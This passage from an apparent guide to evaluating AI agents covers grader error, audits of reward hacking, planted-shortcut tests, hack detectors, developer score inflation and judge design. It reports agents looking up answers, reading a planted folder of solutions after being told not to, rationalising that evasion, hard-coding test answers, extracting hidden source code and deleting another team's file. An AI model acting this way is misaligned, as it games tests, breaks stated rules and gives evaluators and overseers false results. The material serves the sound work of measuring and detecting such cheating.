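Choosing among attempts can inflate a score even if the agent learns nothing. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task it can't do, and the grader passes each wrong attempt with probability 0.10, independently of the others. The grader rejects all eight with probability 0.90⁸, or about 0.43. At least one therefore passes 57% of the time, nearly six times as often as with a single attempt.

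If the agent sometimes succeeds, choosing an attempt by the grader's verdict raises its true success rate, but by less than it raises the score. Suppose the agent succeeds on 5% of attempts at each task, and the grader's TPR is 0.90 and its FPR is 0.10. One attempt passes with probability 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.14, and at least one of eight attempts passes with probability 1 − 0.86⁸ = 0.70. Only 0.045 / 0.14 = 32% of passes are real, so the attempt that the developer keeps is a real success on about 23% of tasks. Choosing by verdict therefore raises the true success rate from 5% to 23% and the reported rate from 14% to 70%.

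Correlated errors change this result. In the extreme case, the grader passes every wrong attempt at one task in ten and rejects every wrong attempt at the others. The chance of at least one wrong pass is then 10%, whether there is one attempt or eight. If the grader instead passes half of the wrong attempts at one task in five and none at the others, the average error rate is still 0.10, but the chance of at least one wrong pass in eight attempts is 0.20 × (1 − 0.5⁸), or about 20%.

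Correlated errors do more harm to a measure that requires every attempt to pass, such as τ-bench's pass^k. If a grader passes 10% of wrong attempts, eight wrong attempts at a task would all pass on 10% of tasks when its errors are fully correlated, but on only one task in 100 million when they are independent. Correlation also makes repeated votes by the same judge on one attempt less useful, since the judge may repeat its mistake. Training also reinforces a loophole more easily when it works every time. A tester can estimate the correlation by grading eight wrong attempts at each of several tasks and counting the tasks on which at least one passes.

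An agent can also choose among attempts within a single run. In one *BAITBENCH* task, every label is a coin flip, so no honest method can be expected to score above 50%. The public test in the smallest version has 20 rows. An agent that tries 20 unrelated sets of guesses and keeps the best has about a 70% chance of scoring at least 70% on that test. The result looks like progress, but on new data the same method would be right half the time.

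### Shortcuts during a run

An agent can exploit a grader during a run without having trained against it. Suppose the booking agent discovers that the test website's database is open to anyone on the network, and adds a reservation for flight 212 on June 3 at $280 directly to the database, without using the website. A grader that checks the flight, date and price passes this attempt because the final state is correct.

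*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, measured how often agents take such shortcuts on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles. In each puzzle, the agent has to exploit a security flaw to obtain a secret string called a flag. The grader checks only whether the submitted flag is correct, so an agent that finds a published solution gets the same credit as one that exploits the flaw. The researchers gave 22 models web search and ran each on 23 puzzles of medium difficulty under three prompts. They audited all 1,518 traces for cheating, defined as searching for a puzzle's flag or solution, or looking for the answer in the files and settings of the test environment.

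When the prompt contained no rule against cheating, the models passed 210 of 506 attempts, or 41.5%. The audit found cheating in 78 of these passes (37.1%), which left 132 clean passes, or 26.1% of all attempts. All but one model cheated at least once. A second prompt told the models to solve each puzzle legitimately and not to search for the answer. The table shows results for some of the models under both prompts.

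| Model | Passes, no rule | Clean passes, no rule | Passes, with rule | Clean passes, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 11 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 17 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

Clean passes measure legitimate work better than total passes do, but they can badly understate what a model can do. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8 puzzles cleanly without the rule and 20 with it, so it could evidently have solved many of the puzzles it looked up. Across all models, the clean rate rose from 26.1% to 36.0% when the prompt included the rule. Each model attempted each puzzle only once per prompt, so Kouremetis and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from differences of four puzzles or fewer.

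The 37.1% figure also depends on a broad definition of cheating. A pass counts as cheated if the agent tried a shortcut at any point, even if the search found nothing and the agent then solved the puzzle itself. Without a rule in the prompt, the agents also had no instruction against using the search tool this way. These passes are still poor evidence of hacking skill, but some of them reflect unclear instructions more than dishonesty. The broad definition helps explain why earlier audits of Cybench found much less cheating. NIST found it in about 0.3% of logs, and another audit found it in 3.4% of successful traces.

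A third prompt listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. It lowered the share of passes obtained by cheating to 5.9%, but eight models still had at least one such pass. Between the first prompt and the third, the number of runs that cheated by web search fell from 161 to 25, while the number that searched the test environment for the answer rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had never searched the environment began to do so. A rule in the prompt can therefore reduce one kind of cheating without preventing another, and may even encourage it.

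The newest models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates for the three Google models differ by a factor of nearly eight, so the maker's name is not enough to predict how often a model will cheat.

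The tracker's definition covers more than fooling a grader. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files and deleted a large file that another team was using. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private to keep them out of training data, which also makes them hard for others to check. A benchmark maker can use these rates to decide which agents to audit most closely, but not to estimate how many passes on another benchmark are hacks.

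### Auditing the runs that passed

The simplest audit is to read a random sample of passed runs from each agent. Useful signs are that the agent

- opened a reference solution, a hidden test or the grader's code
- searched the web for the task's name or its answer
- changed a test, a scoring script or the records that the grader checks
- wrote special cases for particular test inputs
- gave an answer that nothing earlier in the run explains
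- mentioned a shortcut in its reasoning or its final report.

If 5% of passed runs are hacks, an auditor who reads 20 passed runs has a 64% chance of seeing at least one hack, and needs to read 59 for a 95% chance. The auditor should read each run from the beginning. On Cybench, when the prompt had no rule against cheating, half of the agents that cheated had started by 42% of the way through the run, and agents rarely started in the last quarter. An audit of scores needs only the passed runs, but an audit of behavior should also include failed runs, since 89 of the 167 Cybench runs with cheating and no rule didn't pass.

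A second judge can check every run for forbidden methods, while the grader decides whether the work is done. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three models attempted 1,860 command-line tasks with instructions to pass the tests without solving the tasks. A judge then read the 4,848 passing runs and labeled 75% as hacks, a much higher rate than normal because the researchers had asked for hacks. They checked the first 49 environments with a reported hack by hand and found no false alarms. The judge's positive findings therefore seem reliable, but this check doesn't measure how many hacks it missed.

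Simple text searches can catch what a judge misses in a long run. Kouremetis and colleagues noticed that their judge missed signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and their transcripts averaged 111. They added a program that searched for telltale commands and web searches containing the name of a hacking competition. It raised many false alarms, since a command that reads a flag can be part of a legitimate attack. The judge rechecked each alarm, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

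### Planting a shortcut

A tester can detect exploitation without relying on a judge by planting a shortcut and recording which agents use it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced this method with text-based games. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied it to 89 realistic command-line tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They put a folder called "admin" in the agent's workspace, containing the reference solution and the tests. A program logged every access to the planted files during the run, and the researchers read the log afterward.

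They tested five models with five different prompts. For three of these prompts, the table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent accessed the files.

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 16.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 0 |
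| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 0 |

The general warning in the middle column is the most realistic test of a prompt, because a benchmark maker who knew about a leak would close it. That warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models but didn't help with Gemini. In *BAITBENCH*, a rule against relying on leaks and duplicates lowered the hacking rate by only 6.2 points. Agents probably find it easier to stay out of a named folder than to judge which patterns in their data won't hold elsewhere.

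The log proves that an agent accessed the files, but not that it meant to cheat. The folder's readme describes the contents but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The intent is clearer in other cases, such as when the prompt told GLM-5.2 not to read the folder and it ran the reference solution anyway, reasoning that running a file isn't reading it.

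The method also misses every hack that doesn't involve the planted files, so Roth and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound. As with *BAITBENCH*, the rates don't show how often agents find shortcuts elsewhere. Hacking rates also depend heavily on the type of shortcut. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on two other tests of reward hacking. The models hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, but at most 2% on the benchmark from *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026). Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often with the planted folder and least often on ImpossibleBench. A tester should therefore plant the kind of shortcut that the real benchmark might contain.

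### Checking the hack detector

A judge that looks for hacks makes errors like any other grader, so it too needs to be tested against human labels. Two published tests seem to give conflicting results about how good such judges are.

*EvilGenie* consists of 154 hard programming problems. The test files are in the agent's folder, where the agent can read or edit them. Gabor and colleagues had several models check the final programs of two coding agents for hacks. On problems with clear requirements, GPT-4.1 made no errors and GPT-5 made one, a false alarm. Across all 308 programs, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 1% of the honest ones and missed 2 of the 12 hacks.

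With only 12 hacks, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 46%. It could also be higher than the test suggests, because people mainly reviewed programs that at least one automatic method had flagged. The judge's task was fairly easy, since each program was short and a hard-coded answer is visible in the code.

*BAITBENCH* reports less favorable results. Its two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs (kappa 0.87), but each matched the human label on only 19 of the 25 cases that people also labeled. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so this 76% is not an estimate of the judges' overall accuracy. The judges gave the same verdict on 23 of the 25 cases, and people rejected that verdict in 5 of them, so agreement between judges is no substitute for human labels.

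These results are compatible because one test consists mostly of easy cases and the other of hard ones. Before using a detector, a tester should have people label a random sample of runs, including some the detector marked as clean, and should report the hard cases separately.

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if hacks are rare. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5, in which 18 of 789 runs were hacks. METR's detector missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. At those rates, it would catch 15 of the 18 hacks and flag about 35 of the 771 honest runs. Only about three in ten flagged runs would be hacks, so a person should check each flagged run before changing its score.

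For code, detecting exploitation with hidden tests takes less work. *EvilGenie* held back up to ten test cases for each problem. A program that passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one may contain memorized answers. Of the 14 programs that did this, only 7 were hacks. Another 3 used rough shortcuts, which the paper classified separately, and 4 were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The hidden tests also failed to catch three programs by Claude Code that passed every test without solving the problem in general.

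Agents sometimes hack in response to a faulty grader. On nine *EvilGenie* problems, the grader rejected valid answers or contained incorrect tests. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, hard-coded answers on four of the nine, compared with 0.7% of the other problems. An auditor who finds many hacks on one task should check whether an honest solution could have passed.

### Scoring a run that hacked

Once an audit has confirmed a hack, someone has to decide how to score the run. The Cybench attempts without a rule in the prompt show how much the choice matters:

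| Treatment of cheating | Clean or counted passes | Attempts counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count cheated passes as successes | 210 | 506 | 41.5% |
| Count cheated passes as failures | 132 | 506 | 26.1% |
| Exclude cheated passes | 132 | 428 | 30.8% |
| Exclude every run with cheating | 132 | 339 | 38.9% |

Counting hacks as failures measures how often the agent did the task by permitted means. It is the best default for a published score because an agent then can't gain from a hack. It understates ability if the agent could have solved the task honestly, as Claude Opus 4.8 often could.

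Excluding every run in which the agent cheated assumes that it would have succeeded in those runs as often as in the others. This is probably too generous, since Roth and colleagues found that agents hack more on harder tasks, so the remaining runs tend to be on easier ones. Excluding only passes obtained by cheating is harder to justify, because failed runs with cheating still count.

A benchmark maker can avoid some of this guesswork by closing the shortcut or stating the rule clearly, then rerunning the affected tasks. If that is too expensive, the maker should report the number of hacked runs and two scores, one counting hacks as failures and the other counting them as successes. If the two scores are close, it hardly matters how hacks are counted.

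Some models' scores depend heavily on whether cheating counts as success. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours) when cheating counted as failure, which is METR's standard rule, and more than 270 hours when it counted as success.

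METR also tried discarding the runs with cheating. R&D World reports that this gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removed the data for several of the longest tasks. According to The Decoder, only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take 16 hours or more, so a few verdicts can change the estimate a lot. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's abilities.

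## Checking how developers obtained their scores

A lenient grader can inflate a developer's score even if no agent cheats and every published figure is true. Before reporting a score, a developer has to choose a judge, decide which tasks still work, set the number of attempts and pick a version of the agent. Each choice may be reasonable, but a developer who can see how the options affect the score will tend to choose the ones that raise it, and part of the gain may come from the grader's errors.

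### Choices that raise a score

The grader is the first thing to check. A judge's error rates depend on both its model and its prompt, so a report should name the model and print the prompt. If the judge gives points instead of a verdict, the pass mark matters too. The grader that Shahidi and colleagues used at Meta scores code patches from 0 to 100. At the normal pass mark, four models passed 64% to 73% of one set of tasks. When the researchers lowered the mark to 10, the same patches passed 98% to 100% of the tasks.

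Some developers correct a judge's verdicts by hand, which helps only if they check passes as well as failures. The company behind Browser Use reported a score of 89.1% on WebVoyager after people reviewed the tasks its judge had marked "unknown" or "failed" (Zunic, *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent*). Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, object that this procedure can't catch failed tasks that the judge marked as passed.

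On 1,000 attempts, the example grader from the start gives a score of 41% when the true rate is 30%. If people recheck only the rejected attempts, they restore the 30 successes the grader missed, and the score rises to 44%. Each correction is right, but together they move the score further from the true rate.

Developers also remove tasks, often because changes to live websites have made them impossible. Browser Use removed 55 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks, and OpenAI removed 35 before reporting 87.0% for the model behind Operator (*CUA eval extra information*, 2025). Counting every removed task as a failure lowers Browser Use's score to about 81% and OpenAI's to about 82%, which shows the most each could have gained from the removals. The unfair gain is probably smaller because some of these tasks were impossible, although Akkil and colleagues consider many of Browser Use's 55 difficult but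 possible.

Readers can tell whether a developer removed tasks by comparing the number of tasks in the report with the benchmark's full size, but they need the task list to find rewritten tasks. Skyvern, which reported 85.85% on WebVoyager, published its entire evaluation run. Akkil and colleagues found that Skyvern had changed a search for a five-star cookie recipe to a search for one with at least 4.5 stars.

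The number of attempts can affect a score more than any of this. "Pass@1" usually means the success rate of single attempts, while "pass@4" counts a task as done if any of four attempts succeeds. An agent with a 40% chance on each independent attempt scores 40% on pass@1 and 87% on pass@4. Google's Project Mariner scored 83.5% on WebVoyager without tree search and 90.5% with it. Tree search lets an agent explore several paths, so the higher score is fair if users get it too, but it isn't comparable with another agent's single attempt.

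Reports should also say which failures justify a retry. Some WebVoyager evaluations counted a CAPTCHA (a test meant to block automated visitors) as a failure, and most didn't mention the problem. Akkil and colleagues allow a retry only if the cause clearly lies outside the agent, so a bug in the agent's software doesn't qualify.

A developer can also tune an agent against a judge without training the underlying model. In *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, Müller describes how Browser Use later reached 97% on Online-Mind2Web. The company had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, test the web agent, look for the causes of its failures and revise its software. It ran several sessions in parallel, each for 20 cycles. Browser Use had also built the judge, so a change that only made failures more convincing to that judge would have looked like progress.

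Müller and the company limited the loop to training data and rejected changes that fitted single tasks. Scores also rose on older datasets that the loop had never seen. This is good evidence against memorized tasks, but weaker evidence against overfitting to the judge, because new tasks can't reveal that overfitting if the same judge grades them. Müller says that the company aligned the judge with human graders but gives no agreement figure. Human verdicts on the final runs, or scores from a second judge that played no part in development, would help readers check for this overfitting.

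Testing many versions and publishing the best score inflates the result even without a loop. Suppose a developer tests ten versions on 300 tasks, and each has a true score of 60%. Each result has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 300), or 2.8 points. If the results vary independently, the best of the ten will score about 4.4 points too high on average. Running the best version again removes that luck but not the grader's errors, and it may be the version whose failures the grader passes most often. The report should state how many versions the developer tested and whether the published score comes from a new run.

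### Why the WebVoyager scores were so high

In early 2025, several web agents had WebVoyager scores close to 90%. Xue and colleagues then tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 websites. At least two people graded each attempt, and a third settled disagreements. Four agents scored between 28% and 31%, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 scored 56.3%, and Operator scored 61.3%. One of the four, SeeAct, dated from early 2024, so the newer ones had apparently not improved on it.

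The table compares three of the agents' scores on the two benchmarks.

| Agent | WebVoyager, developer's score | How the developer graded | Tasks removed | Online-Mind2Web, human graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 89.1% | Modified WebVoyager judge, with people rechecking "failed" and "unknown" | 55 | 30.0% |
| Operator | 87.0% | Automatic judge running on GPT-4o | 35 | 61.3% |
| Agent-E | 73.2% | One person per task | None | 28.0% |

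A lenient judge can't fully explain the gap in scores. Agent-E scored 45 points lower on Online-Mind2Web than on WebVoyager, even though its developers had people grade its WebVoyager attempts.

For the other two agents, we can roughly limit how much the judge contributed to the gap by looking at how often its verdicts differed from human ones. On Online-Mind2Web, the verdicts of the WebVoyager judge running on GPT-4o differed from human verdicts on 28.7% of Browser Use's attempts. Even if every difference was a wrong pass, Browser Use's score from the judge would have been only 58.7%, about 30 points below its published score. For Operator, the verdicts differed 23.3% of the time, so its score from the judge could have been as high as 84.6%. The judge might therefore explain nearly all of Operator's gap but at most about half of Browser Use's. Both limits assume that the judge errs about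 as often on WebVoyager.

Regrading the same attempts gives a more direct estimate. The WebVoyager judge probably added less than twenty points to the score of the newer agent that Rosset and colleagues regraded.

The best evidence about the tasks comes from the simple search agent, which solved 51% of the sampled WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of the 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks that Xue and colleagues also ran it on. The difference of 29 points has a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 42. On Online-Mind2Web, the agent solved nearly half of the easy tasks, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones. A more capable agent's score might fall by more or less than this on the harder benchmark.

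The effect of shortcuts on scores is the hardest to isolate. A search could solve 51% of WebVoyager tasks, but that figure doesn't measure how often Browser Use or Operator solved them that way. OpenAI gave its agent the WebVoyager questions without further instructions, while Xue and colleagues told agents not to use Google Search on Online-Mind2Web. The two evaluations therefore differed in their tasks, grader and rule about searching.

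The step limit may also have differed between the two tests. Xue and colleagues stopped Browser Use after 25 steps. In its developer's own WebVoyager test, the agent averaged 36.2 steps on Google Flights and 32.7 on Booking.com. If both tests counted steps the same way, the 25-step limit would have ended many attempts early.

A third score for Operator narrows the possibilities only a little. Akkil and colleagues revised WebVoyager, had people grade 535 tasks, and measured 68.6%. The judge may not account for all of the 18-point difference from 87.0%, because the researchers also replaced easy tasks with harder ones and failed any attempt that finished on the wrong website. Several of them work for Emergence AI, which makes Agent-E, a competitor of Operator.

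To separate the causes, researchers would need to run one agent on both sets of tasks, with and without permission to search, and have both the judge and people grade every trajectory. Xue and colleagues didn't do this. Their results are strong evidence that scores near 90% overstated what these agents could do on the web in general, but they don't show how much each cause contributed.

### Scores from different graders

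Changing the judge can raise an agent's score even if the agent stays the same. Shahidi and colleagues tested this on two additional coding benchmarks, with 105 and 150 tasks, which they had built with Benchmark Factory. GPT-5.5 graded the work twice and Claude Opus 4.8 once. Opus ranked the agents in the same order as GPT-5.5 but scored them about 11.5 points higher. A developer who graded last year's agent with GPT-5.5 and this year's with Opus could report a gain of that size without any improvement in the agent.

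The researchers therefore fix the grader as part of the benchmark, and they warn that anyone who changes it must set a new pass mark. The stable ranking is encouraging, but it comes from only two benchmarks for one organization, and the order changes in other comparisons.

Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025) reported both human verdicts and verdicts from WebJudge, the official automatic judge of Online-Mind2Web. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a leaderboard run by a browser company, lists the paired scores:

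| Agent | Human graders | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

WebJudge gave three agents lower scores than human graders did, but it gave Claude 4.5 a higher score. Claude 4.5 trailed the other Claude model by six points under human grading, a difference that could be chance, but led it by almost 12 under WebJudge. Comparing one agent's human score with another's WebJudge score would be even more misleading. Navigator's human score is 21 points above Gemini's WebJudge score, but the two agents' human scores are only 10 points apart.

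Scores on Online-Mind2Web have since risen to the level that WebVoyager scores reached in 2025, but the evidence behind them varies. Yutori (2026) reports 97.3% for a newer version of Navigator. The company had measured 94.5% itself, and the benchmark's makers and an outside company raised the figure after human evaluation. This is good evidence that web agents have improved greatly. Browser Use used its own judge to measure its 97%, although it published its prompts, results and verdicts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 92.8%, but Müller, whose company competes with OpenAI, notes that OpenAI published neither the judge nor the results for each task.

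Changing judges can be justified. Müller argues that a judge given only screenshots may treat correct answers as invented if the agent extracted them with code and never displayed them. But a developer who changes judges should grade the same runs with the old judge too, so that readers can see how much of the gain comes from the switch.

OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* sets rules intended to standardize these choices. WebJudge must run on o4-mini, developers must leave the agent's own statements out of the judge's input, and each attempt must start on the named website. Entries now also need a human evaluation in addition to a WebJudge score, according to *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* from Careerflow, the company that supplies the human graders.

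### Selective submission

Some leaderboards rank models by people's preferences instead of testing whether their work is correct. On Chatbot Arena, visitors vote for the reply they prefer from two anonymous models, and the site turns these votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the site let some developers test several versions privately and choose which results to publish. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

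If all 27 had been equally good, the highest rating would have been about two standard errors too high on average. With a standard error of 10 rating points, luck would have added about 20 points. LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the paper's findings. It said that testing before release helps developers find the versions people like best, and that a developer who chooses to submit more versions isn't treating other developers unfairly.

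That reply has some merit, and the effect of luck also shrinks as a published model collects new votes. But new votes don't remove the advantage of a version that pleases voters without being more useful, and they don't help if the public receives a different version.

In April 2025, Meta advertised the high LMArena rating of a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had optimized for conversation. It labeled this version as experimental but released a different one to the public, which later ranked far lower. LMArena changed its policies and said that Meta should have made the customization clearer. Readers should therefore check that the model on the leaderboard is the one that users can get, and ask how many other versions the developer tested.

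### What a score report should disclose

The AI company Poolside publishes more about its evaluations than most developers. *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026), which covers its coding model, links to the full trajectory of every attempt in the final evaluation. It also gives the number of attempts per task, the step limit and the computing resources, and names the model that graded answers on the one benchmark with a model as judge. The company's earlier *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) includes a log of changes to the evaluations.

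Poolside also discloses that its model cheated. During training, a judge flagged more than half of the model's trajectories on SWE-bench tasks, mostly because the model had found the published fix online. After Poolside added an instruction against using such solutions, the rate generally fell below 2%, with exceptions on two other benchmarks. Poolside calibrated the judge on trajectories that people had labeled but gives no error rates, so the low rate could mean that the model rarely cheated or that the judge missed many cases. Anyone can read the trajectories to check.

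Comparisons with other models need more caution. Poolside uses the highest published score it can find for each competitor. This is generous to the competitors, but it mixes results from different graders and test software.

Reading trajectories can also show how a model got a suspicious score. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, May 2026) describes how a Poolside model gained about 20 points on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend, without a similar gain on other benchmarks. The team read the runs and found that the model had copied solutions from the project's version history. People outside a company can look for the same warning sign, a large gain on one benchmark but not on similar ones.

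A report should disclose at least:

- the judge's model, prompt and pass mark, and what material it sees
- its TPR and FPR on human-labeled attempts by the agent in question, with the number of labels
- every task that the developer removed or changed, and why
- the number of attempts, the rule for retries and how the developer combined the results
- how many versions the developer tested, and whether the judge's verdicts guided development
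- how many passed runs an audit classed as hacks
- the trajectory and verdict for every attempt.

The last item raises the most serious objection, because a trajectory that solves a task contains the solution. Other developers may accidentally train on it, and an agent with web access may find it during a test. Appen's *When an Agent Passes the Test but Misses the Point* argues that a benchmark is informative only while the agent can't get the answers, and recommends private test sets. Appen sells evaluation services and so may benefit from this advice, but some agents did search for published solutions, which supports its argument. Some developers also can't publish their tasks. For example, the benchmarks that Shahidi and colleagues built contain Meta's internal code.

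Another objection to publishing a judge's prompt is that a developer could use it to search for wording that the judge accepts, or to train an agent on the judge's verdicts. But keeping the prompt secret gives little protection against a developer who can submit work repeatedly and see the verdicts. It also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes such as WebVoyager's instruction to believe claims that the screenshots don't show.

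These objections apply mainly to tasks, trajectories and prompts. A developer can publish error rates, the number of attempts and the number of removed tasks without revealing any answers. For private tasks, it can let an independent auditor read the trajectories and publish the findings. It can also release the trajectories once it retires the tasks.

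## Making a grader stricter without rejecting good work

Changing what evidence a lenient grader sees, and how it must use that evidence, works better than running it on a stronger model or telling it to be strict. Those two fixes are the quickest, and both can lower the FPR, but they often make the grader reject more good work.

### A stronger model

When Rosset and colleagues changed only the WebVoyager judge's model, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, its false positive rate on the in-house attempts fell from 0.45 to 0.10, but its false negative rate rose from 0.24 to 0.44. The effect on a published score depends on how often the agent succeeds. The table compares the success rates people found with those the judge would report, calculated from the published error rates.

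| Attempts by Fara-7B | People | Judge on GPT-4o | Judge on GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140, in-house labels | 58% | 63% | 37% |
| 106, Browserbase labels | 16% | 65% | 37% |

The stronger model overstated the success rate on the Browserbase attempts by 21 points, compared with 49 for the weaker model. On the in-house attempts, it understated the rate by 21 points, while the weaker model overstated it by 5. The stronger model gave both sets the same success rate, although people found more than three times as many successes in one as in the other.

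A stronger model can make a judge worse at separating success from failure. Switching WebJudge from o4-mini to GPT-5.2 lowered its FPR but raised its rate of wrong rejections by more, so its Youden index on the in-house attempts dropped from 0.45 to 0.36. *VeriCUA* reports a similar result for a different checklist judge, whose balanced accuracy on the difficult OSReward trajectories fell from 62.5% to 58.4% when it was switched from Gemini 3 Flash to the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

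### Telling the judge to be strict

A strict prompt is easy to write, but its effects are hard to predict. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, compared a strict prompt with a neutral one on a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. Two people had marked each student's work out of 35, and their marks differed by 2.61 points on average. The neutral prompt asked the model to be strict but fair. The strict prompt asked it to be harsh and to give incomplete or faulty work the minimum defensible score. It also included the instruction "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

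With the neutral prompt, the marks that 17 open-weights models gave were off by 2.9 to 7.5 points on average. With the strict prompt, 14 of the 17 were off by at least 8 points, and three of those gave almost every student zero. The leading closed models were more accurate with the strict prompt than most of the open-weights models, but their errors also grew. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.4 to 4.4 points and Claude Opus 5's from 3.5 to 5.2.

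The harsh tone caused little of the error. Changing only the adjective moved the error by about 1 to 2 points, whereas the sentence about partial credit on its own made two of three models stop grading. That sentence contradicts the marking scheme, which awards partial credit. In two runs the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the zeros came with an explanation that listed partial credit.

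On a second exam, in machine learning, the same strict prompt made ten of the models grade worse and seven grade better. Most of the models had marked this exam too generously, so the added harshness offset an existing error. The seven that improved had not necessarily become better at telling good answers from bad ones, and the same prompt would make them too harsh on an exam they already marked fairly.

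These were exams with partial credit, so the size of the effect may not carry over to pass-or-fail verdicts on agents. Still, a judge's prompt should specify what evidence a pass requires, because "be strict" leaves the model to decide. For flight 212, the prompt could require a screenshot that shows a confirmed reservation. It shouldn't require the airline's confirmation page, since a list of the passenger's upcoming trips would also prove that the flight was booked.

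Training can also make a grader less sensitive to its prompt. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small open models on about 3,900 human-marked answers. After training, the models agreed with the human markers at least as well as another human marker would, and harsh prompts changed their average error by no more than 0.32 points.

### WebJudge: selecting the evidence

WebJudge separates the selection of evidence from the verdict. Xue and colleagues designed it in three steps:

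1. A model reads the task and lists the key points that a successful attempt must satisfy. For the booking, these would be flight 212, June 3, a price of at most $300 and a completed reservation.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. Only screenshots that reach a set threshold go on to the next step.
3. The model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and decides whether the attempt succeeded.

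This keeps evidence from the middle of an attempt without giving the model too many images. WebJudge's agreement with people stayed fairly high even on Operator's attempts of 80 steps, where the two older designs did much worse.

Even with better evidence, a grader's strictness can depend on the model it runs on. On Online-Mind2Web, WebJudge running on GPT-4o gave all six agents higher success rates than people did, by an average of 7.8 points. Running on o4-mini, it gave all six lower rates than people did, by an average of 3.8 points. The o4-mini version was closer to the human figures on this benchmark, but the GPT-4o version was closer on AgentRewardBench.

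The second step needs a separate call to the model for every screenshot, which is expensive for long attempts. Xue and colleagues trained a small model, WebJudge-7B, to do this step, so each attempt needs only two calls to a large model. Average agreement with people rose from 85.7% to 87.0%, and also rose on the three agents whose attempts they had left out of the training data.

### The Universal Verifier, step by step

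The Universal Verifier goes further by collecting evidence for each requirement separately. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics, the lists of criteria it scores against, produced about half of its gain in agreement with people. Many of the rubric improvements removed reasons to reject good work. For example, one task asked for a live music event in Nashville and songs by its performers. An early rubric also required ticket details, a link to the event and links to the songs, so the agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Once the requirements that the task hadn't included were removed, the agent earned 5 of 6 points and passed.

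Suppose the fare on flight 212 is $280 and the user has given the agent permission to pay. The agent fills in the form, never submits it and reports that the flight is booked. The Universal Verifier would handle the attempt roughly as follows, with points invented for illustration:

1. It writes the rubric from the request alone: find flight 212 on June 3 (3 points), confirm that the fare is within the limit (2 points) and complete the booking (5 points). In early versions, the same call wrote and scored the rubric, and the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met.
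2. It rates every screenshot against every criterion. The search results are relevant to the first two criteria, and the completed form to the third.
3. It keeps the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and records what they show. The last one shows a completed form with no sign of a reservation.
4. It checks the rubric's assumptions against the screenshots and drops any criterion whose condition didn't arise.
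5. It scores the rubric from the agent's text and actions, then again with the screenshots. The first pass might give the agent 10 points because it claims to have booked. The second gives it 5, because screenshots override claims. A difference between the two scores signals that the agent may have made something up.
6. It looks for actions the user didn't ask for, such as buying travel insurance.
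7. It decides separately whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Here the answer is no.
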